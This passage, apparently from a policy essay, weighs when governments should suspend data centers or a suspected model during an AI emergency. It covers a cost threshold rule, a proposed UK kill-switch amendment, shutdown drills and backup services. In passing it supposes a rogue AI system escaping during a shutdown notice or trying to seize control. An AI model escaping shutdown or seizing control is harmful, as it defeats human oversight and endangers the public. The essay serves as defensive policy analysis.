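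The two positions are compatible if the government treats the parts of the order separately. The one-day rule also applies to each renewal. Suppose three days of tests have reduced the chance that the alarm is true from 10% to 1%. Another day of full suspension would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm at an expected cost of $19.8 billion, so the government should let the full suspension expire. Suspending only the suspected model for another day would cost about $1 billion and, if it works as well, prevent the same expected harm, so the government should renew that part. Ordinary cloud services could come back automatically, while the model stayed off until investigators cleared it.

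The UK amendment proposed by Alex Sobel takes a middle course. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, a data center would have to take steps to reduce the risk and introduce monitoring before resuming. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. The conditions for restarting are sensible for a site that had hosted the dangerous system, but they could keep hundreds of unrelated sites closed while inspectors checked them. Notice makes an orderly shutdown possible but gives the system time to escape. The government had not endorsed the amendment. In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

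### Drills

Sobel's amendment would also make data centers install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write escalation protocols and train with them. Such exercises would show whether officials can reach the right people at night, whether the list of suspect machines is accurate, and whether buildings thought to contain only AI chips also store hospital records.

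Practicing restarts can lower the cost of a suspension. If operators learned to restart in one day instead of two, a one-day order would cause two days of disruption instead of three, and c would fall from $20 billion to about $13 billion. The threshold would drop from 4% to 2.6%. Operators would have to practice by switching real systems off and on, perhaps one building at a time on a quiet night. A tabletop exercise like RAND's can reveal gaps in a plan but can't measure how long a restart takes.

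### Backup for essential services

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. Spending on backup food, medicine and power supplies therefore indirectly reduces the danger from AI. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to seize control. This is speculative, since deterrence depends on the system weighing its chances much as a hostile government would.

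The argument about leaders is more plausible, although Gruetzemacher offers no study of how leaders behave. The argument also follows from the one-day rule. Suppose a full suspension costs $35 billion a day, including deaths, and the government counts only $50 billion of harm at home. Under the rule, the government should wait unless the alarm is more than 41% likely to be true. If backups such as local copies of hospital records and several days of offline card payments halved the cost of suspension, the threshold would fall to 26%.

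Leaders who are more willing to suspend data centers will also do so more often in response to false alarms. That is acceptable if the backups work, because each false alarm then does less harm. If the backups exist only in plans, ministers will suspend too readily and discover the harm afterward. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments' existing plans for national emergencies are robust. Officials should therefore count a hospital as protected only after it has spent a day working from its backup.

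Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. These backups would be useful even if no government ever ordered a suspension. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects accidents involving AI to become a normal part of economic life and argues that countries able to absorb them will gain more from the technology over time. If hospitals had lost their servers in South Korea's fire or the strikes in the Gulf, local copies of patient records would have helped. A finance ministry can justify much of the spending as protection against ordinary failures, without agreeing on how likely an AI emergency is.
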